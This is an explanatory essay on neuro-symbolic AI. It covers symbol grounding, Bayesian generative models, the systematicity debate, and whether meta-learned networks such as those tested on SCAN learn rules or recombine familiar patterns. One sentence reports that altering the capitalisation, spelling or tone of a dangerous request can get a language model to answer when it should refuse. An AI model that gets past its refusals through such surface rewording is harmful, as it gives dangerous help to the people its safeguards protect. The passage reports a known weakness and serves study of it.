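# Joining learned representations with symbolic and generative structure, and whether the resulting concepts transfer

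## Learning from data, reasoning from structure, and the proposal to join them

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with explicit structures such as logical rules, programs and probability models. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the right answers in a set of examples. An explicit structure is something a person can read and edit, such as a rule of arithmetic, a grammar, or a diagram of which diseases cause which symptoms. Researchers hope that a system containing both will learn from messy data, as networks do, and still give correct answers in situations unlike any in its training data. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when psychologists and philosophers were debating whether neural networks could model human thought.

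Adding two handwritten digits is a simple task that can introduce most of the vocabulary. Given images of a 4 and a 5, for example, a system should answer 9. Researchers call the task MNIST-Add, after MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use it in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* to explain how neuro-symbolic systems work and go wrong.

One way to do the task is purely bottom-up, which means learning a mapping from observations to concepts or predictions by fitting it to data. Someone labels many pairs of images, each with its sum, and trains a network to choose among the nineteen possible answers from 0 to 18. Nobody tells the network about digits or addition.

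Top-down structure starts instead with an explicit model of how unseen causes produce the observations. Here the model would pick two digits, add them to get the sum, then draw each digit in somebody's handwriting. Addition doesn't have to be learned, because the author of the model wrote it in. The drawing step is harder to write, because nobody has a good explicit definition of what makes a scribble a 4.

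In a hybrid system that adds two handwritten digits, a network takes one image at a time and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits, and a written rule, Y = C₁ + C₂, turns the digits into a sum. C₁ and C₂ are concepts, which are variables inside the system that its designers intend to represent a reusable property, object, relation or operation. A symbol is the name that the rule uses for a concept or one of its values, such as "4". Grounding is the link between a symbol and the inputs it is supposed to describe, here between "4" and images of handwritten 4s.

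A network that learns only from sums may not ground its symbols as the programmer intended, because the sums don't specify what each symbol means. Marconato and colleagues point out that it might use the symbols for the left digit to describe the right one, and vice versa, and still get every sum right. This problem mostly doesn't arise in ordinary logic programming, where a symbol means whatever the programmer uses it to mean.

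### Generative models and the posterior

The recipe for producing digit images is a generative model, which is a probability model of how data, actions or goals come about. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) think of such a model as a simulator that makes random choices. Running the simulator forwards produces possible data, but it is mostly useful for working backwards, from observed data to the hidden choices that probably produced them.

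Bayes' rule does the working backwards. Write *h* for a hypothesis, *d* for the data and *H* for the set of hypotheses under consideration:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h' \in H} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(h | d), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

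Suppose an image shows an upright stroke with a small bar at the top. In this invented example, 3 in every 100 handwritten 1s look like this, as do 2 in every 100 handwritten 7s, and no other digit does. If all ten digits are equally common, the priors cancel and the posterior is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 0.6 for a 1 and 0.4 for a 7. Now suppose the digit is added to another that is plainly a 5, and the sum is 12. The likelihood of that sum given a 1 is zero, so the arithmetic raises the posterior for a 7 from 0.4 to 1.0.

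### Four kinds of novelty

Test cases are in-distribution when they come from the same range and mixture of cases as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they don't. For example, new images from the same collection of digits are in-distribution. The term "out-of-distribution" is too broad to be useful on its own. It covers at least four kinds of novelty that need separate treatment, because a system can handle one and fail at another.

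The mildest case is a new combination of familiar parts. For example, the training data may contain many 4s and 5s, but never a 4 next to a 5. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example of a model that has learned "red" and "car" separately and now has to handle "red car". This ability is usually called systematicity. The survey also describes a careful way to test it, which keeps the individual parts about as frequent in the test as in training and changes only how they combine, so that a failure can't come from rare parts. The digit hybrid passes almost by construction if it reads each image separately. A network that maps image pairs directly to sums may also pass, but its design doesn't guarantee it.

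A system should also handle inputs longer than those it has seen, an ability researchers call productivity, or length generalisation. For example, a system that has seen "A and B" should manage "A and B and C", and one that has added single digits should add three-digit numbers. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) includes systematicity and productivity in a set of five tests for neural networks. The other three examine how a model handles synonyms, whether it works out small phrases before large ones, and whether it favours rules or exceptions during training.

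Applying a new rule to concepts a system has already learned, such as multiplying digits where it used to add them, is easy only if those concepts are grounded correctly. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule later gains an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. Emergency is the only new concept. If training left the car classifying pedestrians as red lights, the confusion had no effect under the first rule, because both mean stop. Under the second rule, the car may drive at a pedestrian.

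The last case is a new concept. If the digit system is given the letter A, which stands for ten in base sixteen, its network has no output for the letter and its rule has no value for it, so both need to change.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a neural network should be able to handle new combinations at all. The best-known statement of the dispute is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They and the connectionists agreed that minds contain representations of the world, but disagreed about whether those representations have parts, the way sentences have words.

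An existing argument that mental representations have parts was that people can understand indefinitely many sentences, which a finite mind could do only by building them out of pieces. But nobody ever understands more than a finite number of sentences, so a connectionist can reject the idealisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore looked for a premise that everyone would have to accept.

They found it by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. But a native speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This is what one would expect if sentences have parts. English allows a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase in that order, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases,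 so a speaker who can understand one arrangement can understand the other. If sentences were unanalysable wholes, the two would be no more related than the words "rabbit" and "tree".

The same argument applies to thought. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this to be mostly true of animals too. They doubted that anyone would find an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger. If abilities to think come in clusters like this, the clustering needs an explanation, and the one given for sentences works here too, which is that the two mental representations contain the same parts.

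Networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn described them, have no such parts. A node labelled "John loves the girl" is a single node, and the label is only for the researcher. The node's presence doesn't determine which other nodes exist. A network could therefore have gaps that real minds do not. It could represent that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, or infer P from "P and Q" for some premises but not others.

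They then conceded, though people often forget it, that one can build a network that has a node for "a loves b" only when it also has one for "b loves a". Such a network would behave systematically, but it would have no mechanism that enforces the pattern, and the only such mechanism they knew of was a symbolic architecture. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, likewise read the 1988 claim as saying that associative learning cannot guarantee systematic behaviour by design, which is much weaker than saying that no network could show it.

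Critics disputed the premises. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had been putting structured representations into networks for years. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that others replied that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. This reply has some support, since people, like large language models, let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid.

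Paul Smolensky's tensor product representations, from 1990, show what structure inside a network might look like. The problem they solve is that adding up the vectors (lists of numbers) for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same total as for "dogs chase cats". Smolensky's method gives each word a filler vector *f* and each position a role vector *r*. It multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of its role, which gives a grid of numbers, and then adds the grids. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a version with an extra linear step, given by *W* and *b*, which reshapes the total into a vector of the right size:

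$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The filler vector for "cats" is the same whether cats are chasing or fleeing. This addresses a problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn object to in a footnote, where they discuss a proposal to use unrelated, indivisible features for John-as-agent and John-as-patient.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of seven large language models, none of them designed to contain such structure. Replacing a model's own vectors with the formula's changed its behaviour little. The formula also worked for pairings absent from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The researchers could also edit the vectors. After they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

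This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce representations with shared parts. It does not provide the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since nothing in the architecture ensures that another network, or the same one on another task, will learn such representations. Their side can also fall back on a dilemma presented in *Systematicity redux*. A network fails as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, and if it does so by implementing a symbolic language of thought, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory. The second objection matters little to anyone who wants a working system rather than a theory of the mind.

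### The proposal: structure narrows the search, data do the rest

Fodor and Pylyshyn left open how a mind full of structured symbols learns. *How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) offers an answer, starting from the problem of how people learn so much from so little data. After seeing a few horses, a two-year-old uses the word "horse" more or less correctly. The puzzle is why the child takes the word to mean all horses, rather than all animals or all horses except Clydesdales.

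Bayes' rule favors "all horses" as the meaning of "horse" because it does well on both likelihood and prior. If the word meant any animal, it would be a suspicious coincidence that three random examples were all horses, so "all animals" has a low likelihood. "All horses except Clydesdales" fits the examples as well as "all horses", but it is an arbitrary category and an unlikely meaning for a common word, so it has a low prior.

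The hard part is having sensible hypotheses and priors to begin with, and abstract structure supplies them. Twenty objects have over a million possible subsets, and a new word might name any of them. If the learner assumes that words name branches of a particular family tree of the objects, 19 candidates remain.

The medical example in *How to Grow a Mind* is more dramatic. Take 16 yes-or-no facts about patients and ask which cause which. There are roughly 10⁴⁶ possible causal networks. Suppose the learner assumes that the facts divide into diseases and symptoms, and that causes run only from diseases to symptoms: about 10²³ remain. Tell the learner which six are diseases and which ten are symptoms, and the number falls to about 10¹⁸. (The last figure is easy to check. Six times ten gives 60 possible links, each present or absent, and 2⁶⁰ is about 10¹⁸.)

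A learner can also acquire the abstract assumption from data. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe hierarchical models that use Bayes' rule to infer both specific causal links and, at a higher level, general principles about what sorts of links to expect. In their demonstration, a model without the higher level needed data on about 1,000 patients to recover the true network perfectly, and still inferred false links from 80. With the higher level added, 80 patients were nearly enough. Data on 20 patients were enough for the model to learn that diseases cause symptoms, before it could identify which disease caused which symptom. Tenenbaum and colleagues call this "the blessing of abstraction". It occurs because evidence about every link in the network bears on the general principle, while each link has only its own evidence.

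Related models can add a category when an object fits none of the existing ones, which partly addresses the problem of new concepts.

The proposal is that abstract structure limits what a learner has to find out, and data fill in the rest. Tenenbaum and colleagues pointed out that a smaller set of hypotheses helps only if the truth lies inside it or close by. A learner who is certain that symptoms never cause diseases will learn quickly but will always be wrong about any symptom that does. Tenenbaum and colleagues also acknowledged that common-sense physics or psychology seems to need hypotheses as expressive as computer programs, that they did not know how to constrain learning with hypotheses that flexible, and that the general-purpose methods for computing posteriors in such models were very slow.

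### What each half lacks alone

The medical data came as a clean table with one column for coughing and one for fever, so someone had already done the grounding, the step that links symbols to raw observations. Hand-built structure tends to break on raw input, which is why Sinha and colleagues call parsing noisy data with manually designed grammars brittle.

A second weakness remains even when the input is clean, because a model can draw inferences only about the variables its author included. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, illustrate this with a basketball game in which the star player is out. Any fan takes the absence into account at once, but a hand-built model with no variable for absent players cannot, however well it handles everything else. Adding that variable fixes only this case, and the model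 would still need others to account for snow or a change in tactics.

Networks have roughly the opposite problem. They produce an output for any input, but that output may rest on superficial patterns in the training data. The digit network that predicts sums directly might do well by associating certain pairs of shapes with certain totals. Much larger networks show signs of this too. Griffiths and colleagues argue that recent models have considerably weakened the historical case against networks, but they also report that changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can lead a language model to answer it when it should have refused. Such failures may diminish as models grow, but researchers disagree about whether growth alone will remove the need for explicit structure.

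### Three ways of joining them

The most direct method lets the network supply probabilities to a fixed structure. For the digits, with images x₁ and x₂:

$$P(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{c_1 + c_2 = y} P(c_1 \mid x_1)\,P(c_2 \mid x_2)$$

The probability of a sum is the total probability of all the digit pairs that add up to it. If the ambiguous stroke from before, 0.6 for a 1 and 0.4 for a 7, is paired with a digit that is certainly a 5, the system gives 0.6 to a sum of 6, 0.4 to a sum of 12 and exactly zero to every other sum. Because the formula is smooth, an error in the sum can pass back through it to correct the network's reading of the images, so labels for the sums alone are enough for training. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 100 for two single digits to 100 million for two four-digit numbers, so practical systems have to find shortcuts for computing the summation.

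In the second arrangement, the network proposes hypotheses and the structure tests them. Marconato and colleagues describe a version known as abductive learning. During training, the network guesses the digits. If the guess contradicts the known sum, a reasoning step searches for the nearest set of digits that matches the sum, and the network trains on those digits as if they were true labels. The rule can be any piece of logic, since no error signal has to pass through it. But suppose the images show a 4 and a 5, the label is 9, and the network reads 4 and 6. Changing one digit could give 4 and 5 or 3 and 6. Both add up to 9, so the choice depends on how the designer measured "nearest".

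Both methods need a person to write the rules beforehand, so neither helps when the rules lack a variable that nobody anticipated. In the third method, the network also writes the rules. Wong and colleagues give a language model a plain English description of a sporting event, some results, and some questions. The language model translates the results and questions into code, adds background knowledge that seems relevant (stronger athletes tend to row faster, for instance), and combines these into a probabilistic program, a program with random choices that defines a probability distribution. A general-purpose inference procedure then conditions the program on the results and computes the posterior. If someone mentions an injury, the language model can add a variable for injuries at that point.

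That handles the absent basketball player, at least in principle, but it shifts the risk of error to the program the language model writes. The inference procedure uses whatever program it is given, so if the language model omits the injury or reverses its effect, the posterior will be coherent but wrong.

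## Whether sequence networks learn rules or familiar patterns

How much explicit structure a network needs depends on what it can learn without any. Researchers often study this with sequence-to-sequence networks, which read one string of symbols and write another. They train the networks on small artificial languages, because the inventor of a language knows its rules exactly and can choose which combinations to leave out of training.

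### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best known of these languages. Its 13 words form 20,910 navigation commands, each of which translates into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. The networks were recurrent, which means they read a command one word at a time.

When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right after training on 80% of all commands, and one trained on only 4% still got about 93% right. But a random split leaves little in the test set that is new. Even with only 2% of the commands in training, every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after" had also appeared in training, about eight times on average.

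Longer answers were much harder. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% right on commands that needed 24 to 48. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too soon was a large part of the problem but not all of it. Another network succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, the only command lengths paired with the longest action sequences in training. It failed on short commands that needed long answers, such as "jump around left thrice", which has four words but takes 24 actions.

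Lake and Baroni also tested whether the networks could combine a new verb with familiar phrases. In training, the networks saw "jump" only by itself, but saw other verbs in the full range of phrases, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". They then failed almost completely to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, later gave the same test to a transformer, the newer kind of network behind today's language models. With ordinary training, it got 99.27% of the commands wrong.

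Researchers have argued about what SCAN measures. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used tests that only rearrange well-practised words, such as "jump", "around" and "right". The networks generalised considerably better, but according to *Compositionality decomposed*, the experimenters still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well at the reverse task of translating actions back to commands. The "jump" test is also a little unfair. Training never rewarded the network for putting a newly introduced word into a longer phrase, so there was no particular pressure on it to treat "jump" like "walk".

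### Meta-learning for compositionality

The method in the 2023 paper, meta-learning for compositionality, gives a transformer the missing practice by training it on many small languages instead of one, so that it learns how to pick up a language from a few examples.

Training consists of 100,000 episodes. For each episode, a program draws a hidden grammar with four words for colours and three function words that repeat or rearrange colours. A fixed extra rule translates everything else from left to right. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 study examples, each with its answer, and 10 queries. The network receives a query and all the study examples as one string and writes an answer. Training then adjusts its weights to make the correct answer more likely. Memorising the meaning of "dax" does not help, since it may mean red in one episode and "repeat three times" in another.

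At test time, the network gets study examples from a new grammar while its weights stay fixed, so it can learn about the new language only from those examples.

Here is a cut-down episode, based on the language that Lake and Baroni used for their comparison with people:

| Study input | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| dax fep | RED RED RED |
| dax kiki wif | GREEN RED |
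| dax kiki wif fep | GREEN GREEN GREEN RED |

The word "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it. The last example also shows that "fep" applies before "kiki", because the reverse order would give GREEN RED repeated three times. "Lug" appears only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

In the query "lug fep kiki dax fep", the left side gives BLUE BLUE BLUE, the right side gives RED RED RED, and "kiki" swaps them, so the answer is RED RED RED BLUE BLUE BLUE. The answer to another query, "wif kiki lug fep", is BLUE BLUE BLUE GREEN. Someone who knows the rules can work out this second answer, but so can someone who notices that the query has the same shape as the last study example and changes the colours. Most of the later dispute is about whether the networks apply the rules or adapt a familiar example.

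Lake and Baroni gave the full version of this language to 25 people without special training. The participants got 80.7% of the queries exactly right, and 72.5% of those with longer outputs than any they had studied. A common mistake was to translate each word, including the function words, as a single colour. The best of ten trained networks got every query right when it gave its most likely answer. When the experimenters instead sampled answers from the probabilities it assigned, it was right 82.4% of the time.

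The closeness of the network's accuracy to people's (82.4% and 80.7%) is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni replaced the right answer with an imitation of a typical human mistake in 20% of training cases, a share they chose to match human accuracy. A symbolic model that knew the correct grammar and made the same sorts of mistakes predicted people's answers about equally well (its log-likelihood was −357.2 and the network's was −358.1, where closer to zero is better). The network had a clear advantage only in a second experiment, where people guessed the meanings of words without any examples and the network had trained on other people's guesses.

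The method also had an error rate of only 0.22% on the "jump" test in SCAN, but it got everything wrong on the test with longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the episode's queries don't resemble its study examples. They also concluded that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to generalize to unfamiliar kinds of episodes.

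### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm and colleagues examined how much the high scores prove. They distinguish three levels of evidence. Level 1 is accuracy on a standard test set. Level 2 is whether a network keeps applying the rules when the experimenter deliberately changes the length or structure of the problems. Level 3 is recovering an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and checking that it accounts for the network's answers. They tested the first two levels on their own copy of Lake and Baroni's transformer, the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released, and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with a separate memory for the study examples.

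At Level 1 the transformer got 95.2% of new queries right and the LSTM 87.8%. However, the test set contains few new structures. If one ignores which words stand for which colours and functions, 178 of its 200 grammars repeat a combination of three rule forms from training. Another 21 combine familiar forms in new ways, and one contains a new form. The easiest types of query also make up about three quarters of the set. On queries where the outermost function can take a whole phrase on both sides, the transformer's score falls to 74.0% and the LSTM's to 48.9%.

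Some odd failures also don't show up in the averages. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, examines one of the worst test episodes. The only study example containing the word for "twice" also contains the word for "thrice", and the network often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". Only 41% of its sampled answers in that episode were correct.

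For Level 2, Willkomm and colleagues first lengthened the queries. As inputs grew from two to eight symbols, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. The training data had included these lengths, though mostly the shorter ones, and both models could still reproduce at least 99% of the study examples. Accuracy fell similarly when the grammar and examples stayed the same and only the queries got longer. At nine symbols, one more than the training maximum, the transformer scored 16.3%, and at ten or more it scored below 1%.

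More study examples could also lower accuracy. The transformer, which had trained with 14 per episode, got 2% of new queries right when it received 40. It also failed to copy most of the answers it had been shown, whereas the LSTM stayed at 80% or more.

The next tests used rules of unfamiliar forms. Every function in training refers to its arguments between two and eight times in total. For example, "repeat three times" has three references. A rule with a single reference just returns its argument, so if "dax" is RED, then "dax" followed by the new function word is also RED. The transformer scored 0% on new queries with such rules. In a closer look at the same rule, it usually wrote the colour twice. On a function with three arguments instead of the usual one or two, it got 34% of new queries right, although it reproduced every study example of the rule.

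The most telling experiment kept to what the networks had practised. In the query *a f b g c f d*, the letters a to d stand for colour words, f swaps the phrases on either side of it, and g keeps them in order. In one version of the language, the study examples imply that the right grouping is f(f(a, g(b, c)), d). First g gives b c, then the inner f moves a to the end to give b c a, and finally the outer f moves d to the front to give the answer, d b c a.

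The transformer answered the inner part, *a f b g c*, correctly every time. When given the result in place of that part, as *b c a f d*, it answered correctly 98.8% of the time. But it got none of the 5,000 full queries right. It answered every query of the same length that used f three times, so length does not explain the failure. It also scored only 2.6% on the corresponding chain with g at both ends, again after answering the parts almost perfectly. The LSTM rarely got both parts right, so we can conclude little from its failure on the full queries.

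### Recombination or rules

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the networks' success "reflects recombination, not rule abstraction", meaning that the networks fit new symbols into structures they have practised without learning the rules. Some of the experiments support this conclusion much better than others.

The failures on unfamiliar rule forms are weak evidence that the network learned familiar patterns instead of rules, because a system that did look for rules could fail in the same way. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a Bayesian learner for a similar task. Each of its hypotheses is a complete grammar, with four rules for single words, three for functions and one for concatenation. If none of its possible function rules could return an argument just once, it could never learn such a rule, whatever the evidence. The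 transformer's 0% is also a poor test of transfer, because the network reproduced fewer than half of the study examples for these rules even though the answers were in its input, so its failure was not limited to new queries.

As a control, Willkomm and colleagues paired a familiar arrangement of arguments with 19 long output patterns that had never gone with it in training. The transformer scored 95%, about the same as on familiar pairings. The researchers take this success, together with the failures on new forms, as a sign that the transformer substitutes into known structures. But they also note that the study examples for the new pairings look just like examples of rules from training. A learner that infers rules and one that matches patterns should both succeed on these pairings, so the control shows only that rare long outputs did not cause the failures.

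The decline with length is also hard to interpret. On strings of eight colour words with no functions, the transformer got 98.8% right when the string repeated one word but 64.0% when it mixed several. It seems to lose track of its position in a long list. A person who understood the rules perfectly could make the same mistake, although the people in Lake and Baroni's experiment had the study examples in front of them and could work at their own pace.

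The chains are better evidence. Willkomm and colleagues listed every grammar of the training kind that fits the study examples and checked that they all give the same answer to each query. A Bayesian learner that considered only grammars of this kind would therefore get the chains right. So the transformer was not inferring such a grammar from the examples and using it to answer every query.

The transformer's mistakes suggest that it may still have learned something about the individual rules. About 80% of its answers to the first chain were d c b a, a complete reversal. No grouping of the query produces this, because the g between b and c always keeps b in front of c. But half of the imitation human mistakes in its training came from randomly swapping the arguments of functions, and if g swaps its arguments, the result is d c b a. The released network trained without those mistakes also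 scored 0% on this chain, so they do not explain why networks fail on it, but they may explain this network's particular wrong answers, since the other network's were quite different. The network trained without the mistakes answered b a d c in 54.0% of cases, which is the result of applying f to each pair and then joining the pairs with g. Another 36.0% of its answers fit some other grouping, so 90% followed from the correct meanings of f and g and a wrong order of operations.

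A network that answers this way is hard to describe as having no rules. But Willkomm and colleagues warn that they classified each answer separately, so a network might use one wrong grouping for one query and a different one for the next. It would help to check whether the network uses the same groupings throughout an episode. If it does, it has inferred a grammar, but the wrong one.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, offer what may be the strongest evidence that these networks don't learn rules. They tested the released network that had trained only on correct answers, using the language Lake and Baroni had given to people. They gave it 100 new query patterns, each under every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 patterns correctly under every assignment, 25 under none, and 24 under only some. None of the grammars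 treats yellow differently from green, yet on one pattern the network was right 62% of the time when green was the colour it had seen only in isolation, and 16% when yellow was.

Brenden Lake suggested privately that the fixed order of the study examples might be causing the problem. Shuffling the examples raised the figures to 73% for green and 41% for yellow, which still leaves a large gap between colours. It also means that the results depend on the order of the examples when they shouldn't.

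Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the network without any rules whose outputs had length four. The new network was trained to repeat things three and five times, but was unreliable at repeating them four times. They expect that people would fill this gap easily. They are probably right, but neither they nor Willkomm and colleagues tested people on the new problems, so their studies don't show how much worse the networks are than people.

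How far these findings contradict Lake and Baroni depends on how one reads their claim. The condition they set covers the collapse beyond eight symbols and most of the failures on unfamiliar rules, but not the chains, whose rules and lengths were all within the training range. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of systematicity, not human-like accuracy. But Lake and Baroni said they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and they used human performance as their standard. The original result meets that standard for the queries they tested.

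The obvious remedy is more practice, and Lake has since argued, in a 2025 paper with Kazuki Irie, that suitable incentives and practice can overcome several classic weaknesses of neural networks. More practice might remove the failure or only shift it to longer chains. One could test this by training the network on chains of three functions and testing it on chains of four, and Willkomm and colleagues propose an experiment along these lines. They doubt that practice could ever guarantee success.

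### Large language models

The transformer in these experiments is tiny by current standards, with about 1.4 million parameters (adjustable weights). Making it bigger in the same set-up does not seem to help much. Willkomm and colleagues found that widening it from 32 to 128 units raised its score on the standard test set from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width to 256 added only 2.1 percentage points. They did not report how width affects the chains. Results from a slightly bigger network with the same training are also weak evidence about large language models, which are trained on an enormous variety of text and code.

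Large language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, which is very similar to what the test in meta-learning for compositionality requires. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, GPT-4 scored 58% on this task in Lake and Baroni's supplementary experiments. That was a preliminary test of a model from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced it, so the figure is mostly of historical interest.

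*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tests whether people and language models can extend a pattern using grammatical form alone. The models consistently did worse on passive sentences than on active ones. They appeared to generalise by syntax only when an analogy based on meaning could lead to the same answer, while people had no difficulty using form alone. The small networks are in almost the opposite situation, because "dax" and "fep" mean nothing outside an episode, and a network trained only on such words can use only form.

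## How training variety affects the reuse of learned concepts

Lake and Baroni's networks saw "jump" only by itself in training and then failed on longer commands that contained it. An obvious remedy is more training data, which could mean more examples of the same combinations or a wider range of combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated these two kinds of increase in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, using pictures instead of commands.

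### More images or more combinations

Each of their experiments has two concepts, such as colour and shape, with n values each, which makes a grid of n × n combinations. The network trains on k combinations for each value, and the rest are for testing. With n = 3 and k = 2, the grid might look like this:

| | ball | cube | cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | train | train | test |
| **blue** | test | train | train |
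| **green** | train | test | train |

Uselis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to name the colour and shape in each image. Every colour and shape appears equally often in training, as a careful test of systematicity requires. Other properties, such as position and rotation, vary from image to image but are not labelled. The researchers tried to make success as easy as possible, even using the test images to choose the best checkpoint from each training run. This inflates the scores, which makes the failures more convincing.

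With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations, but accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on new ones. A 95% drop leaves a network far below the one in three it would get by guessing. The likely reason is that, as the grid shows, no red object in training is a cone, so colour is evidence about shape, and on the test images that evidence always points away from the right answer. The networks usually kept one of the two concepts and lost the other. On coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell by no more than 17%.

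When the networks were then given up to four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower. This is the paper's main evidence that quantity alone doesn't help, but it is weaker than it looks because the experiment used k = 1, so every red object was a ball and every ball was red. A network that uses only colour gets both the colour and shape labels right on every training image, and more images of the same combinations would not expose the mistake. The appendix reports a better test, which repeats the experiment with k = 2 on photographs of real objects, and more images didn't help there either.

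Training on more combinations of digit and colour improved accuracy on new ones. With 60,000 training images in each case, accuracy was 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours and 95.1% when it appeared in eight. A vision transformer, which is a different kind of network, scored 71.0% and 94.5%. Adding more values to each concept also helped, even with k fixed. This is surprising, because the network is then trained on a smaller share of the possible combinations, and each colour rules out more shapes.

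*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) contains a similar result for robots that follow short commands. The robots always trained on a third of the possible commands. Their success rate on the rest was 85.1% with a vocabulary of six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, and 29% with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. But the robots with the larger vocabulary also trained on more commands (60 instead of 16), so their higher success rate could be due to the wider range of words, the greater number of commands, or both.

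### Adding up concept vectors

Uselis and colleagues explain success by the way a network represents a combination. In the ideal case, the network's internal vector for an image is a sum with one vector for each concept value:

$$f(\text{red}, \text{cube}) = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}$$

Smolensky's tensor product representations are sums of the same sort. If the formula holds, three familiar combinations are enough to work out a fourth:

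$$f(\text{red}, \text{cube}) = f(\text{red}, \text{ball}) - f(\text{blue}, \text{ball}) + f(\text{blue}, \text{cube})$$

This holds because, when each term on the right is replaced with its sum, the two ball vectors cancel, as do the two blue ones, which leaves red plus cube. For example, suppose the vector for a red ball is (3, 1), for a blue ball (1, 1) and for a blue cube (1, 4). Subtracting the blue ball from the red ball gives (2, 0), the change from blue to red. Adding that to the blue cube gives (3, 4) for a red cube, which the network has never seen. The change from blue to red is the same for every shape, so a classifier that has learned to tell red balls from blue balls can also tell red cubes from blue cubes.

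The researchers measured how closely real networks fit this formula as training covered more of the grid. They also trained new classifiers on the networks' features, using examples of every combination, to check whether the features contained the information at all.

When training covered less than about 10% of the combinations, even these new classifiers got less than 80% right. Between 25% and 75% coverage, the new classifiers got everything right, but the original networks were only 60% to 80% accurate on new combinations. The features evidently contained both colour and shape, but arranged so that a classifier fitted to the familiar combinations misclassified some of the new ones. Above 75%, the sums accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the vectors, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% for most datasets. Greater variety improved both the fit to the formula and the accuracy,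 so these results don't prove that the additive structure causes the success.

Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value are enough to get every other combination right if the features and the training set meet certain conditions. The features must be exactly additive, and the 2n vectors for the concept values must span 2n − 1 dimensions, which stops a change of colour from looking like a change of shape. The training set must be balanced and follow a pattern like the one in the grid above, where each colour shares a shape with the next and the last colour shares one with the first.

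The proof treats each training combination as an equation, such as u(red) + u(ball) = f(red, ball). With two combinations per value, there are 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors. Solving them gives a vector for every colour and shape, and each missing cell is predicted by adding its colour and shape vectors. In the grid, the prediction for the red cone is f(red, cube) − f(blue, cube) + f(blue, cone).

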